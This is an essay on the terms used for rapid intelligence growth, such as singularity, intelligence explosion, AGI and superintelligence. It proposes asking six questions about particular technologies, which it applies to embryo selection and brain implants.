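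The word "self" is also misleading. In Ord's description, one system creates a second, which creates a third, so no system has to change itself. Riemer and Peter's objection about fixed settings therefore applies more to the name than to the process. Speakers could avoid most of these problems by reporting what share of the work AI does and how much better each generation is than the last.

"AGI" has a different problem, because people disagree about whether it already exists. According to the *Language and My Frustration* post, today's chatbots qualify, and anyone who denies it is moving the goalposts. About a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll also thought that AI as capable as a well-trained person already existed. AGI also refers to only roughly human-level intelligence, so anyone discussing minds beyond ours will need a second term.

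Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes "AGI" and wrote about "powerful AI" in a long essay in October 2024. Krohn (2024), in *The Anthropic CEO's Techno-Utopia*, reports that this definition made the biggest splash of anything in it, though Krohn himself is happy with "AGI" when someone defines it well. Amodei returned to the idea in a later essay about what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A commentary, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, lists its five properties:

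- It is smarter than top humans in most fields.
- It can act on its own over long periods.
- It uses digital tools.
- It coordinates many copies of itself.
- It works much faster than people.

The commentary then goes through the list, rating tool use as well under way and speed as achieved in some fields, but it describes significant obstacles to the other three. A reader might think this too pessimistic about, say, acting alone over long periods. They would then be disagreeing with the commentary about what AI can do, because both would be using the same list.

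Amodei's term "powerful AI" is less precise than the list that defines it. "Powerful" does not specify a level of ability, and reporters can ignore the definition. In the same month as the first essay, Fast Company's *Smart look at our AI Future by Anthropic CEO, Dario Amodei* (2024) described that essay as being about superintelligence, which the article explained as "AI that exceeds human intelligence".

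"Superintelligence" has become less precise since Bostrom chose it. Some people mean a machine that surpasses every individual human, while others mean one that surpasses all of humanity working together. In his forecasts at Davos, Musk placed the two about four years apart. The *Language and My Frustration* post points out that, taken literally, the term could even describe AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because it is superhuman at that one task. Bostrom excludes such programs by requiring superiority in virtually all fields, but some people use the word without knowing his definition.

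Some writers on AI risk have therefore begun using "overwhelming superintelligence" for something far beyond all of humanity, hoping the phrase is too clumsy for casual use. Others object to asking whether someone "believes in superintelligence", because it makes superintelligence sound like a creed. A yes might mean that AI will keep improving well past the best humans, that it will invent technology we can't understand, or that this technology would defeat ours in a war. Naam had complained about "singularity" for much the same reason.

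### The White House adopts "Super Intelligence"

In the autumn of 2026, "superintelligence" also acquired an official meaning largely unrelated to Bostrom's. Donald Trump had objected to the name "artificial intelligence" more than a year earlier. The New Republic's *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI* quotes him telling an AI summit that he disliked anything artificial and that the technology was "pure genius".

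On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order justifies the new term by citing the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

The change spread quickly through the government. Newsbeast's Greek report *«Θα απαγορεύσουμε επίσημα τον όρο “Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη”»* cites the medical journal *BMJ* as saying that the National Institutes of Health had adopted it and that PubMed, the main American database of medical research, had notified its users. In October Trump declared that the White House considers anyone who still says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", according to The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super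 intelligence'* (2026), but he did not specify any consequences. The order doesn't bind private companies, but Meta and Musk have started using the new term.

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for a kind of mind that nobody has yet built, while the government's term "Super Intelligence" includes a program that sorts a federal agency's email. The claim "superintelligence already exists" is therefore false in Bostrom's sense and trivially true in the government's. Careful writers can distinguish the two terms with a space and capital letters, but they sound the same when spoken.

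The confusion could have practical consequences. Tom's Hardware reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, with a penalty similar to that for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A court would presumably use whatever definition the bill contained, but a voter who knew only the government's usage might think Sanders wanted to imprison people for making chatbots.

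The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* collects some of the reactions. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thinks developers have good reason to want such a name but calls it "just marketing". Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, complains that it exaggerates what current AI can do and doubts that the public will adopt it. Newsbeast notes that large American news organisations still write "AI" and that the Associated Press style guide prescribes "artificial intelligence". If Coghlan is right about the public, "superintelligence" may regain its older meaning.

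Even so, Bostrom's replacement became a slogan twelve years after he chose it for its precision. People who want to impress will use a word that sounds impressive, whatever its first users meant by it. Politicians probably won't adopt "sudden capabilities increase", but only because it would make a poor slogan. An author can still control the definition, and Amodei's list has the advantage that it would mean the same under any name.

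### The case for keeping the word

Years after MIRI changed its name, Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, asked on Twitter whether "singularity" was still a useful term. He had noticed people using it less and didn't understand why, since many of them still expected an intelligence explosion. When someone explained the alternatives, he objected that "intelligence explosion" sounds like a process, and he wanted a word for the outcome. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that he still used "singularity" for the event and "post-singularity" for the time after it.

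Ladish had found a real gap, since none of the terms in the table describes the period after an intelligence explosion. The explosion might level off after two years, and people would still need a way to talk about the centuries that followed. Historians have the same need when they speak of industrial society as well as the spread of machines.

Soares's "singularity" doesn't quite name the outcome either, because it refers to an event. His "post-singularity" does name the outcome, but he ties the event to the dawn of superintelligence, so "after superintelligence" would work almost as well, at least among people who don't follow the White House's terminology.

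Naming an event also makes more sense if the change is quick. Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, made this point in a 2004 reply to Templeton. In a hard takeoff, he wrote, people might look back and identify "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". He thought Templeton wanted a word for a slow singularity, which was not what Vinge had in mind. If the change takes thirty years, people will never agree on its date, though we use "the Industrial Revolution" without an agreed date.

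The *Language and My Frustration* post offers a different term, "value lock-in", for an outcome in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future. This term is more specific than "post-singularity" about what people stand to lose. But it isn't the outcome Ladish was asking about, because values could become locked in without any superhuman mind. The post even suggests that this may already have happened, when people allowed profit-seeking corporations to act as agents in the world.

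David Wood, who keeps the word despite the confusion around it, answers Templeton's complaint about mathematics. In his Transpolitica chapter, he recalls an 1873 essay in which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used "singular points" to mean situations where an influence too small to notice has enormous results, such as "the little spark which kindles the great forest". Similarly, a single step can determine which of two valleys a traveller on the ridge between them ends up in. Prediction fails in these examples even though nothing becomes infinite. They give the word a respectable scientific sense that fits the event horizon claim better than division by zero does.

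Maxwell's singular points, however, are very common. His other examples include a loose rock on a mountainside and a spore that ruins a potato crop. If this is what "singularity" means, there have been countless singularities, and causing one doesn't require more than ordinary intelligence, since a dropped match can do it. Wood would still have to add that the coming singularity involves minds greater than ours, which is what makes Vinge's claim distinctive.

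Another argument for the word is that it covers several routes to greater intelligence, including those that improve people, which "AGI" and "powerful AI" leave out. Wood lists four routes that Vinge described: more powerful computers, networks of computers, close links between people and machines, and biological improvements to the brain. Progress on each route could speed up further progress on that route and on the others. People with better brain implants, for example, might design better computers, which might then help to design better implants.

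A word for all the routes can be useful in forecasting. If each of the four has an independent 10% chance of producing minds far beyond ours by 2060, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 34%. A forecast limited to AGI would include only 10%. The combined figure is too crude for other purposes, such as regulation, because inspecting data centres would do little to regulate brain implants. This is one reason for the proposal to name particular technologies instead.

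However, other terms besides "singularity" can cover every route. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence applies to any intellect, and Yudkowsky's loop can run through brain implants as well as software. Wood's definition of the singularity is narrower than either. He says it dovetails with Vinge's writings, but it requires AIs to set off the break in history. If biologists enhanced a few thousand people until they far surpassed everyone else, Vinge would count it as a singularity, but Wood's definition would exclude it.

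The last argument is that people notice the word. Dannil disliked Muehlhauser's new title because "intelligence" sounds geeky and "explosion" mostly unpleasant, which didn't suit an emotional book that describes a personal journey and ends with a utopia. Science fiction and Kurzweil had promoted "singularity" for decades, and Dannil thought a serious book should take advantage of this and give the word a better foundation. He predicted that "'Facing The Singularity' would sell more copies". One of Templeton's readers similarly argued that people can learn what a word means and only need a pronounceable label that nobody else has taken.

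MIRI's market research gives some reason for doubt. The researchers it consulted were wary of names that sounded partisan, so a word that attracts readers may put off colleagues. Transpolitica uses "the Singularity" freely, but when it planned a new political project for the 2020s, it moved "transhumanist" into the background because that word tends to provoke hostile reactions.

A term can also draw attention to the wrong thing. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler used "gray goo" for a disaster in which tiny self-copying machines get out of control and consume all life on Earth. He gave it two paragraphs and a note. *Omni*, the magazine that had printed Vinge's column in 1983, brought the phrase to a mass audience in November 1986. In 2004, the British Royal Society judged such machines too remote to concern regulators. By then Drexler was saying,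 "I wish I had never used the term 'gray goo'", because the fear it aroused had interfered with research on nanotechnology that doesn't copy itself.

Everyone understood which disaster "gray goo" meant, but the term was so memorable that people thought of it whenever they heard about nanotechnology. "Singularity" could likewise come to mind whenever people hear about AI research, and its meaning is less clear. But the comparison is only a warning, because a vivid name for a real danger could do a lot of good.

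Dannil's prediction about sales would be easy to test. A publisher could offer the same online book under both titles, show each visitor one of them at random, and ask those who finished the book what it argued. Suppose "Facing the Singularity" attracted 1,300 readers and "Facing the Intelligence Explosion" attracted 1,000. If 60% of the first group and 90% of the second could correctly state the book's main claim, the second title, though duller, would have produced 900 readers who understood the book, compared with 780 for the first.

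## The proposal to speak of getting smarter by particular technologies

Most proposed replacements for "singularity" still describe one process or one level of ability, whatever technology produces it. A more radical proposal is to stop discussing a single event and ask which technology makes which minds better at what, by how much and how soon. For example, two people who disagree about whether the singularity will come by 2045 might ask instead whether a brain implant will let paralysed people write 200 words a minute by 2035. They may still disagree, but they will know what result would settle the question.

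The proposal has no single author. Ramez Naam asked for more specific words in 2014, but he didn't suggest naming technologies, and nobody seems to have set out the whole idea before him. Parts of it are much older, and several come from people who believed firmly in the singularity.

### Where the parts come from

Vinge remarked in 1993 that people who talk about creating superhuman intelligence usually imagine an AI project. He listed three other routes: a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, links between people and computers so close that we could reasonably call the users superhuman, and biological improvements to the human intellect.

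The number of routes made Vinge more confident that one would succeed. But he also noted that all except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, so they could easily fail together. If the three hardware routes succeed or fail as a group, the 34% chance calculated earlier for four independent routes falls to 19%. Examining the technologies separately reveals this dependence, which is easy to miss when discussing "the singularity".

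Vinge comes closest to the proposal when he discusses intelligence amplification. He writes that a direct link into the brain carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise have to communicate through menus. At five bits a letter, that is twenty letters a second, or about 200 words a minute. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely, and scientists would first need to understand the fine structure of the visual system. For the first link, Vinge names the technology, the people it would help, and its capacity in bits a second. He gives no date, and he doesn't discuss whether its users would go on to build better links.

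In the email discussion of September 1998, Robin Hanson said he had asked about Vinge's version of the singularity to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky, one of the singularity's most committed advocates, replied that debate required a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge. His own model was a detailed description of a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself. But he conceded that if the singularity came through changes to the human brain instead, his description and his conclusions would be "totally irrelevant". His concession is a strong reason to name the technology.

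Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" on a web page also titled *What is the Singularity?* The page gives 2 GHz as the speed of current computer chips, so the institute probably wrote it in the early 2000s. Its list of technologies is longer than Vinge's and includes AI, direct links between brains and computers, biological augmentation of the brain, genetic engineering, and detailed brain scans followed by emulation. The institute expected some of these to arrive much earlier than others and thought any one of them would be enough.

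This definition is fairly specific because it requires someone to make something. The website Explaining the Future attributes it to the institute but prefers a wider meaning. By 2009, the organisers of the institute's annual summit had also moved away from it. *Singing the Singularity* (Treder, 2009) quotes them describing the singularity as an "event horizon" in the predictability of technology, which would follow the creation of strong AI or the enhancement of human intelligence. The institute had earlier used the word for the cause of this event horizon.

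The best-known article about getting smarter without a singularity, "Get Smarter" by the futurist Jamais Cascio (2009), appeared in *The Atlantic* that same summer. It begins with the eruption of a supervolcano in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to a few thousand families. Cascio argues that our species survived such crises by becoming more intelligent and can do so again, this time without relying only on natural evolution. He says we have already been extending our minds for millennia, for example through writing, which gave us more usable memory.

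Cascio treats the singularity as an echo of the Omega Point, the culmination of history that Teilhard de Chardin predicted. He also doubts that an AI would improve itself explosively. The Foresight Institute's *Smart Cascio article in Atlantic* quotes his suspicion that a separate artificial mind will be "more a tool of narrow utility than something especially apocalyptic". He therefore discusses drugs, software and networks instead.

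Even so, Cascio does not fully follow the proposal, because he replaces one grand name with another. He expects these technologies to bring about a new epoch, which he calls the Nöocene after another of Teilhard's ideas. According to the Foresight Institute's blogger, his main point is that technology makes us effectively smarter, and it doesn't matter whether the technology is a drug, a pocket computer or Google. The difference matters a great deal for the proposal, because a drug wears off overnight, a search engine fails when the network does, and a change to an embryo's genes lasts for life.

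A writer for Discover kept the word "singularity" but wanted it to describe a gradual process in which people add more and better artificial abilities to their own minds. This definition drops the sudden event, but it does not specify how large each addition would be or when it would come.

### The argument in premises

Nobody has stated the case for the proposal formally, but it would run roughly as follows:

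1. We can check a claim about what a particular technology does for particular minds.
2. Such a claim does not bring in the hopes and fears that people attach to the singularity.
3. People who disagree about the singularity can agree about a technology.
4. So we should discuss the growth of intelligence one technology at a time.

A claim about a particular technology can be easier to check than a claim about the singularity, but only if it also specifies a measure and a date. "Brain implants will transform human thought" is no easier to test than "the singularity is near". A claim with a poor measure can be easy to check but pointless. For example, a company could prove that its headband improves scores on the company's own memory game without showing that it helps anyone remember a conversation.

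The premise about hopes and fears is only partly true. Mike Treder, then at the think tank IEET, complained that the singularity had become "over-invested with emotion, ideological leanings, and tangential agendas". He worried that people who expect a superintelligence to end poverty and disease will feel free to ignore them now. A claim that a drug keeps pilots awake doesn't encourage that kind of neglect. But people also have strong feelings about particular technologies. Genetic engineering reminds many people of eugenics, and the "gray goo" scare was about a single technology, nanotechnology. The proposal would separate these fears, so that people could weigh each one against evidence about the technology concerned.

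Treder wanted to keep the word "singularity". He thought discussion of the singularity was worthwhile if futurists stayed sceptical and humble, and he expected some discontinuity caused by greater intelligence, probably before 2100. The replies to his article show how hard it is to have that kind of discussion. One reader accused him of misrepresenting the believers by quoting a definition that Yudkowsky had written ten years earlier and since disowned. Another answered that most fans of the singularity had learned about it from Kurzweil anyway. They were arguing about who believed what, which required no knowledge of how any technology worked.

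The response to Cascio is better evidence that people can agree about technologies. The Foresight Institute's blogger called his essay the best on the subject in the mainstream press, but noted that transhumanists such as Michael Anissimov rejected Cascio's doubts about self-improving AI. Someone could accept what Cascio wrote about drugs and search engines and still expect the intelligence explosion that he found implausible.

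Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that we lose nothing important by considering technologies one at a time. The main objections are to this premise.

### Six questions

The proposal is easiest to use as a list of questions about any claim that some technology will make us, or our machines, more intelligent:

1. Whose intelligence will increase?
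2. What technology will increase it?
3. How will we measure the increase?
4. How large will it be?
5. How fast will it come?
6. Will the gain speed up the next gain?

The intelligence that grows may belong to a pair or a group rather than to a single person or machine. In Vinge's example of a PhD with a good workstation, the ability belongs to the pair and disappears if someone takes the computer away. The physicist Michael Nielsen first thought of amplification as one person handing over tasks such as multiplication to a computer. He later argued for the claim in the title of his post, *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence*. A group can become better at solving problems because its members find one another more easily, even if none of them becomes more intelligent.

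This question is also about who benefits. Vinge had hoped that amplification would be safer than AI, but one of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that a mind built from scratch might even be kinder than one that inherited our evolved tendency to treat competition as deadly. A forecast that "human intelligence will double" doesn't specify whether it will double for everyone or for the few thousand people who can afford the operation.

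Many arguments about whether we are becoming more intelligent are about how to measure intelligence. The site io9 reported on Cascio's essay under the headline *Google Is Making Us Smarter*, and noted that it was fashionable to say the opposite about the internet. Both sides could be right. Suppose that a group of students can recall 20% fewer facts than students could in 1990 but, with a search engine, can answer twice as many questions in an hour. They would do worse than the 1990 students on a test without computers and much better on a test with them.

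The size of a gain depends on what we compare it with. The blog post *Technologically Enhanced Thiinking* (2009) reproduces Cascio's account of modafinil, a drug that the American military began testing on long-haul pilots in the late 1990s. He writes that it can keep a person awake and alert for well over 32 hours. A pilot on the drug would then have a large advantage over an exhausted pilot without it, but not necessarily over one who has slept.

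We want to know both when a technology will arrive and how long each round of improvement will take. If parents used genetic engineering to have more intelligent children, about twenty-five years would pass before those children could begin improving the method, but programmers can rewrite a piece of software in a week. The Singularity Institute likewise expected rounds of improvement to take longer at first for people with brain implants than for an AI that rewrites its own code.

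A useful invention could start an intelligence explosion only if it helps people make the next gain in intelligence. A drug that keeps a pilot alert for 32 hours is useful, but the pilot does not go on to design a better drug. A chemist who takes it might, but only if tiredness was holding the research back.

### Vinge's prediction rewritten

The abstract of Vinge's 1993 essay opens with a typical sentence about the singularity: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." A version that answers all six questions might be:

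> By 2023, mathematicians using proof-finding software will solve ten times as many problems a year from a published list as equally good mathematicians without it, and programmers using the software will need half as long to write its next version.

| Question | Vinge's sentence | The rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intelligence? | Unstated | Mathematicians working with software |
| What technology? | Unstated | Proof-finding software |
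| Measured how? | Unstated | Problems solved a year from a published list |
| How large a gain? | Beyond human level | Tenfold |
| How fast? | Within thirty years | By 2023 |
| Does it speed up the next gain? | Unstated; he says elsewhere that it would | Yes; the next version takes half as long |

Vinge's sentence clearly answers only the question about speed. Even his date is hard to check, because he predicts that we will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, not that anyone will have created it. In 2023, a defender could have said that we had the means but had not yet used them properly.

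The rewritten version, however, is a prediction Vinge never made. It could be false while his was true, for example if biologists succeeded and the software failed. To represent his view fairly, we would need at least one such sentence for each of his four routes, and a statement that he expected at least one of them to come true. That would be clumsier than the original, but it would let readers see which routes he had good reasons for.

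### Objections to the proposal

The measures themselves may be a problem, because "smarter" is unclear and people tend to measure whatever is easiest. The Singularity Institute's page, for example, compared a human neuron, which fires at most about 200 times a second, with a chip that ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. A mind sped up a millionfold would experience a year in 31 seconds and all the time since Socrates in under 22 hours. Yet the institute thought speed was probably unimportant compared with better thinking, which it called "the hardest part of the Singularity to discuss". It admitted that people often talk about faster or bigger brains because those are easier to argue about.

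Defenders of the proposal can reply that they don't need the word "smarter". They can claim that a technology makes radiologists better at finding tumours or programmers better at finding bugs, without saying whether either group has become more intelligent. This works for individual claims, but it makes it hard to say when a mind has surpassed ours overall, because someone would have to choose which skills count. One of Treder's readers quoted Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute as joking that people overrate whatever they are good at, which is why we imagine intelligence to be useful, and that what we really needed was a "Friendly Artificial Strong" built by someone who could lift very heavy weights.

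A related objection is that the six questions are about amounts, while Vinge and the institute predicted a difference in kind. The institute would count a single mind well beyond human ability as a singularity, even without enormous speed or a long series of improvements. Suppose a committee of apes had answered the six questions about human evolution. Using the institute's figures, they might have reported a threefold increase in brain size over about five million years. That would have been accurate, but no one would have expected poetry or cities from reading it.

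The proposal does have this limit, but so does the word "singularity", which would not have helped the apes foresee cities. At most, they could have taken it as a warning that their measurements might be missing something important. A forecaster who uses the six questions can give the same warning by adding that large gains may have effects that the chosen measure does not capture.

The most serious objection is that a list of technologies can hide their combined effect. Suppose that ten technologies each make researchers 10% more productive and that their effects multiply. Each gain is modest, but researchers who use all ten are about 2.6 times as productive. The combined effect can also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects, as with coffee and a drug that keeps people awake, which partly solve the same problem.

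Feedback between Vinge's routes makes this worse. In the institute's example, biologically augmented humans work on an AI project, so the loop starts with a gain in biology and continues in computing. Someone who studied only one of the two fields would not see the loop.

Asking whether a gain speeds up the next gain can keep the feedback loop in view, depending on how people ask it. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads on average to 0.6 further improvements in AI, and each improvement in brain implants leads to 0.6 further improvements in implants. Both numbers are below one, so an investigator who studied the technologies one at a time would correctly conclude that neither could sustain an explosion alone. Starting from 100 improvements, each technology would produce 60 more, then 36, and so on, until it stopped at a total of about 250.

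Now suppose that each improvement in AI also leads to 0.5 improvements in implants, because AI helps to decode signals from the brain. Suppose too that each improvement in implants leads to 0.5 improvements in AI, because researchers with implants write better programs. If both technologies start with 100 improvements, each gets 60 from itself and 50 from the other in the next round. Each therefore gets 110 improvements in that round and 121 in the one after, and the growth never stops on its own. The investigator's two answers are still correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that no explosion is coming.

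The reply therefore succeeds only if people ask whether a gain in one technology speeds up the next gain in any technology. This small change in wording means the proposal cannot entirely replace talk of an intelligence explosion, because someone still has to combine the separate answers, and the combined claim needs a name. But the proposal can show which numbers the claim depends on. In the example, the explosion disappears if the effect of each technology on the other is 0.3 instead of 0.5, because each round is then 90% as large as the one before.

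Those numbers would be hard to find. Each of the institute's five technologies has its own loop, and there are twenty possible effects of one technology on another. Researchers could measure a drug's effect on memory by giving it to one group of students and a placebo to another. But to measure its effect on the design of brain implants, they would have to give it to the designers and wait, perhaps for years, to see whether the next implant came sooner.

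## The proposal applied to human intelligence

People can already pay for two technologies that might make someone smarter, embryo selection and stimulant drugs, and surgeons are testing a third, the brain implant. A believer in the singularity could count all three as progress towards the same event. The six questions separate them at once:

| Question | Embryo selection | Brain implants | Stimulant drugs |
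|---|---|---|---|
| Whose intelligence? | Children not yet born | So far, patients, mostly with paralysis | Adults, while the dose lasts |
| Measured how? | IQ points | Words a minute or bits a second | Tests of memory and attention |
| How large a gain? | Roughly 3 to 7 points from ten embryos, in theory | None shown in healthy people | About 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations |
| How fast? | About 25 years before the child can do research | Years for a new device, much less for its software | Hours to work, decades between new drugs |
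| Does it speed up the next gain? | Slightly, once a generation | No evidence yet | No evidence yet |

The column headings answer the remaining question, which technology is responsible.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and typically ends up with about five embryos it can test. A laboratory can analyse a few cells from each embryo and compute a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects from the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Parents who want a more intelligent child can have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

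The average gain, compared with implanting an embryo at random, is approximately

gain = 15 × E(n) × √(v/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, which measures how widely scores spread around the average of 100. E(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The variable v is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains across the population. We halve it because only half of the genetic variance lies within families. If the score explains 5%, √(0.05/2) is 0.158, and the gain from ten embryos is 15 × 1.54 × 0.158, or about 3.65 points.

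Much higher estimates circulated a decade ago. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) contains the best-known ones, with a simulated average gain of 11.5 points from selecting among ten embryos. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the embryos of one couple. The formula gives the same answer if v is 50%, ten times the figure in the example above. Their projection therefore assumes a predictor that nobody had built. The blogger expected one within five to ten years.

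*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ using the genetic scores available at the time. The researchers paired participants in a genetic study at random and simulated ten children for each pair. The participants were all young Greek men, but a simulation can combine any two people's genomes. The

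score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 points on average, and choosing the highest-scoring of five gained about 2.5.

Scores have improved since. The developers of a commercial score now report that it explains 16.4% of the variance in a short reasoning test, which would make the gain from selecting among ten embryos about 6.6 points. Scores predict less well between siblings, partly because they reflect family background, which siblings share, and correcting for this lowers the gain to about 5.8 points. But the test has only 13 questions, so luck affects the results, and allowing for that raises the gain to about 7.4 points. On any of these estimates, the gain would be between half and two-thirds of the 11.5 points projected in 2014.

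That assumes the 16.4% is right. The developers kept secret how they calculate their score, so outsiders can't check the figure, and one reviewer recommended rejecting their paper unless they published the details. The drop they found within families was also smaller than the one *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* reported in another group of siblings.

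*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that more data will not help much. It estimates that any score of this kind could explain at most 14% of the variation within families, which limits the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 6 points. For comparison, one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. The commercial score explains about 12.6% of the variation within families on the uncorrected test, just under that limit. However, noise in the tests lowers both figures, so the true limit on the gain is probably somewhat higher than 6 points.

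Real patients would gain less than the formula suggests, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients. Using a 2016 score to choose among ten embryos could in theory gain about 3 points, but the modelled gain was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Even if today's scores doubled those gains, few parents would notice the difference.

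### What parents would be buying

The average gain is also a poor guide to how any one child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues considered a hypothetical score that explains 15% of the variance, close to what the commercial developers claim. They assumed average parents and used the parents' own test results in the prediction. The selected child would have an expected IQ of 106, but 95% of such children should score between 88 and 125, and about one in four would score below 100. The researchers also checked height in 28 large families with adult children. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family's average in five.

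Nobody has done the equivalent check for intelligence in people selected as embryos. The first baby from an embryo that had undergone polygenic screening was born in mid-2020 and is now about six. A 2025 review, *Foretelling the Future*, notes that most of the data on the method come from modelling.

The ethical objections begin with eugenics, which led to forced sterilisation and mass murder in the twentieth century. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, written by one of the groups behind the 2019 study, adds concerns about unequal opportunities, stigma and a change in what it means to be a parent. Choosing an embryo differs from forced sterilisation, but the worry about inequality is hard to dismiss. Even if the service were free, some families would benefit less from it, because the commercial score was built on data from people of European descent and keeps only 66% of its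 effect in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans.

There may also be side effects, because variants that raise IQ tend to slightly raise the risk of autism and anorexia. The commercial developers found no increase in autistic symptoms among American children with high scores, which is reassuring, though they compared children from different families rather than siblings.

Fertility clinics do not offer polygenic embryo screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned against doing so yet, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review from May 2026. In September 2026, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* advised against using the screening alone as a routine way to choose embryos. It examined breast cancer risk, for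 which screening is easier to justify than for IQ.

### How soon the children could help

Small average gains could still matter for research, because they greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If a group's average rises by 7 points and its spread stays the same, the share scoring above 145 rises from about 0.14% to 0.57%, roughly four times as many. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* treats a tenth of all parents as about the most that IVF could reach in the United States. If the children of that tenth averaged 7 points higher, the whole generation would contain about a third more people scoring above 145.

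These people could improve the method, so embryo selection has a feedback loop, but each round includes the twenty-five years they need to grow up. That is a hundred times the three-month floor in the modified Solomonoff model, and better embryo selection does not shorten it. Shulman and Bostrom accordingly expected the effects of embryo selection alone to be "significant (but likely not drastic)" over the next fifty years, with larger effects building up over several generations.

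They also described a way to avoid the wait. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory chooses the best embryos, turns their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combines these to make new embryos, and repeats. No child is born until the last round. *Choose the best of your virtual children* reports that each round might take six months or less. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos for ten rounds would add under 130 IQ points, compared with about 19 for choosing once from a hundred. If this estimate is roughly right, the technique could produce people far more intelligent than anyone who has lived. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* calls it a possible path to superintelligence.

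The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Inbreeding is another obstacle. The laboratory would need many donors to avoid it, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses that the cost would be $1 million to $100 million, and points out that people once expected human cloning soon as well.

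Even if iterated selection worked, it would speed up only part of the loop in which intelligence produces greater intelligence. A laboratory that started in 2030 could finish ten rounds of selection by 2035, but the children would not reach twenty-five until 2060. Scientists of ordinary intelligence would carry out all ten rounds. A full loop would take thirty years, so a century would have room for three. That could change the world a great deal without being an intelligence explosion of the kind Good and Yudkowsky describe. The children might still start one by working on AI, but the rapid improvement would then happen in software.

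### What brain implants restore

A brain-computer interface records the activity of nerve cells while someone tries to speak or move, and software translates the signals into words or cursor movements. The results for paralysed people are now very good. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card et al., 2025) describes a man with motor neurone disease who was paralysed and whose speech was hard to understand. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, averaging about 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job.

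At five bits a letter, 56 words a minute is about 28 bits a second, just over a quarter of the rate Vinge hoped for. The cursor results are lower. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 bits a second, while its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

No implant has been shown to raise a healthy person's intelligence. The speech and cursor trials were not designed to do so, and their results give a healthy person little reason to have surgery. Most people talk at about 150 words a minute, which is faster than they could communicate through the speech implant.

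The closest evidence concerns memory. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated the brains of 25 patients who already had electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy. A computer delivered a small current when it detected that a patient was probably about to forget a word, and the patients remembered about 15% more words. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the current may have partly repaired a fault. Remembering words from a list is also only a small part of intelligence.

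Faster links may not make people think faster either. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. If they are right, a faster link out of the brain would go mostly unused. To speed up thought, an implant would have to change how the brain thinks, and nobody knows how to build one. This argument doesn't apply to links into the brain, but our eyes already take in far more than we can attend to.

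Engineers can retrain a brain implant's software in days or less, but new hardware needs surgery, volunteers and years of follow-up. In an early trial in 2004, a paralysed man received an array with 96 electrodes. Neuralink's first patient received 1,024 electrodes twenty years later, which is a doubling about every six years. Much of the recent progress in implants comes from AI, including language models that predict which word the patient probably meant. For the mutual feedback described in the last section, implants would also have to speed up AI, and there is no sign of that yet.

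### What stimulants do for healthy adults

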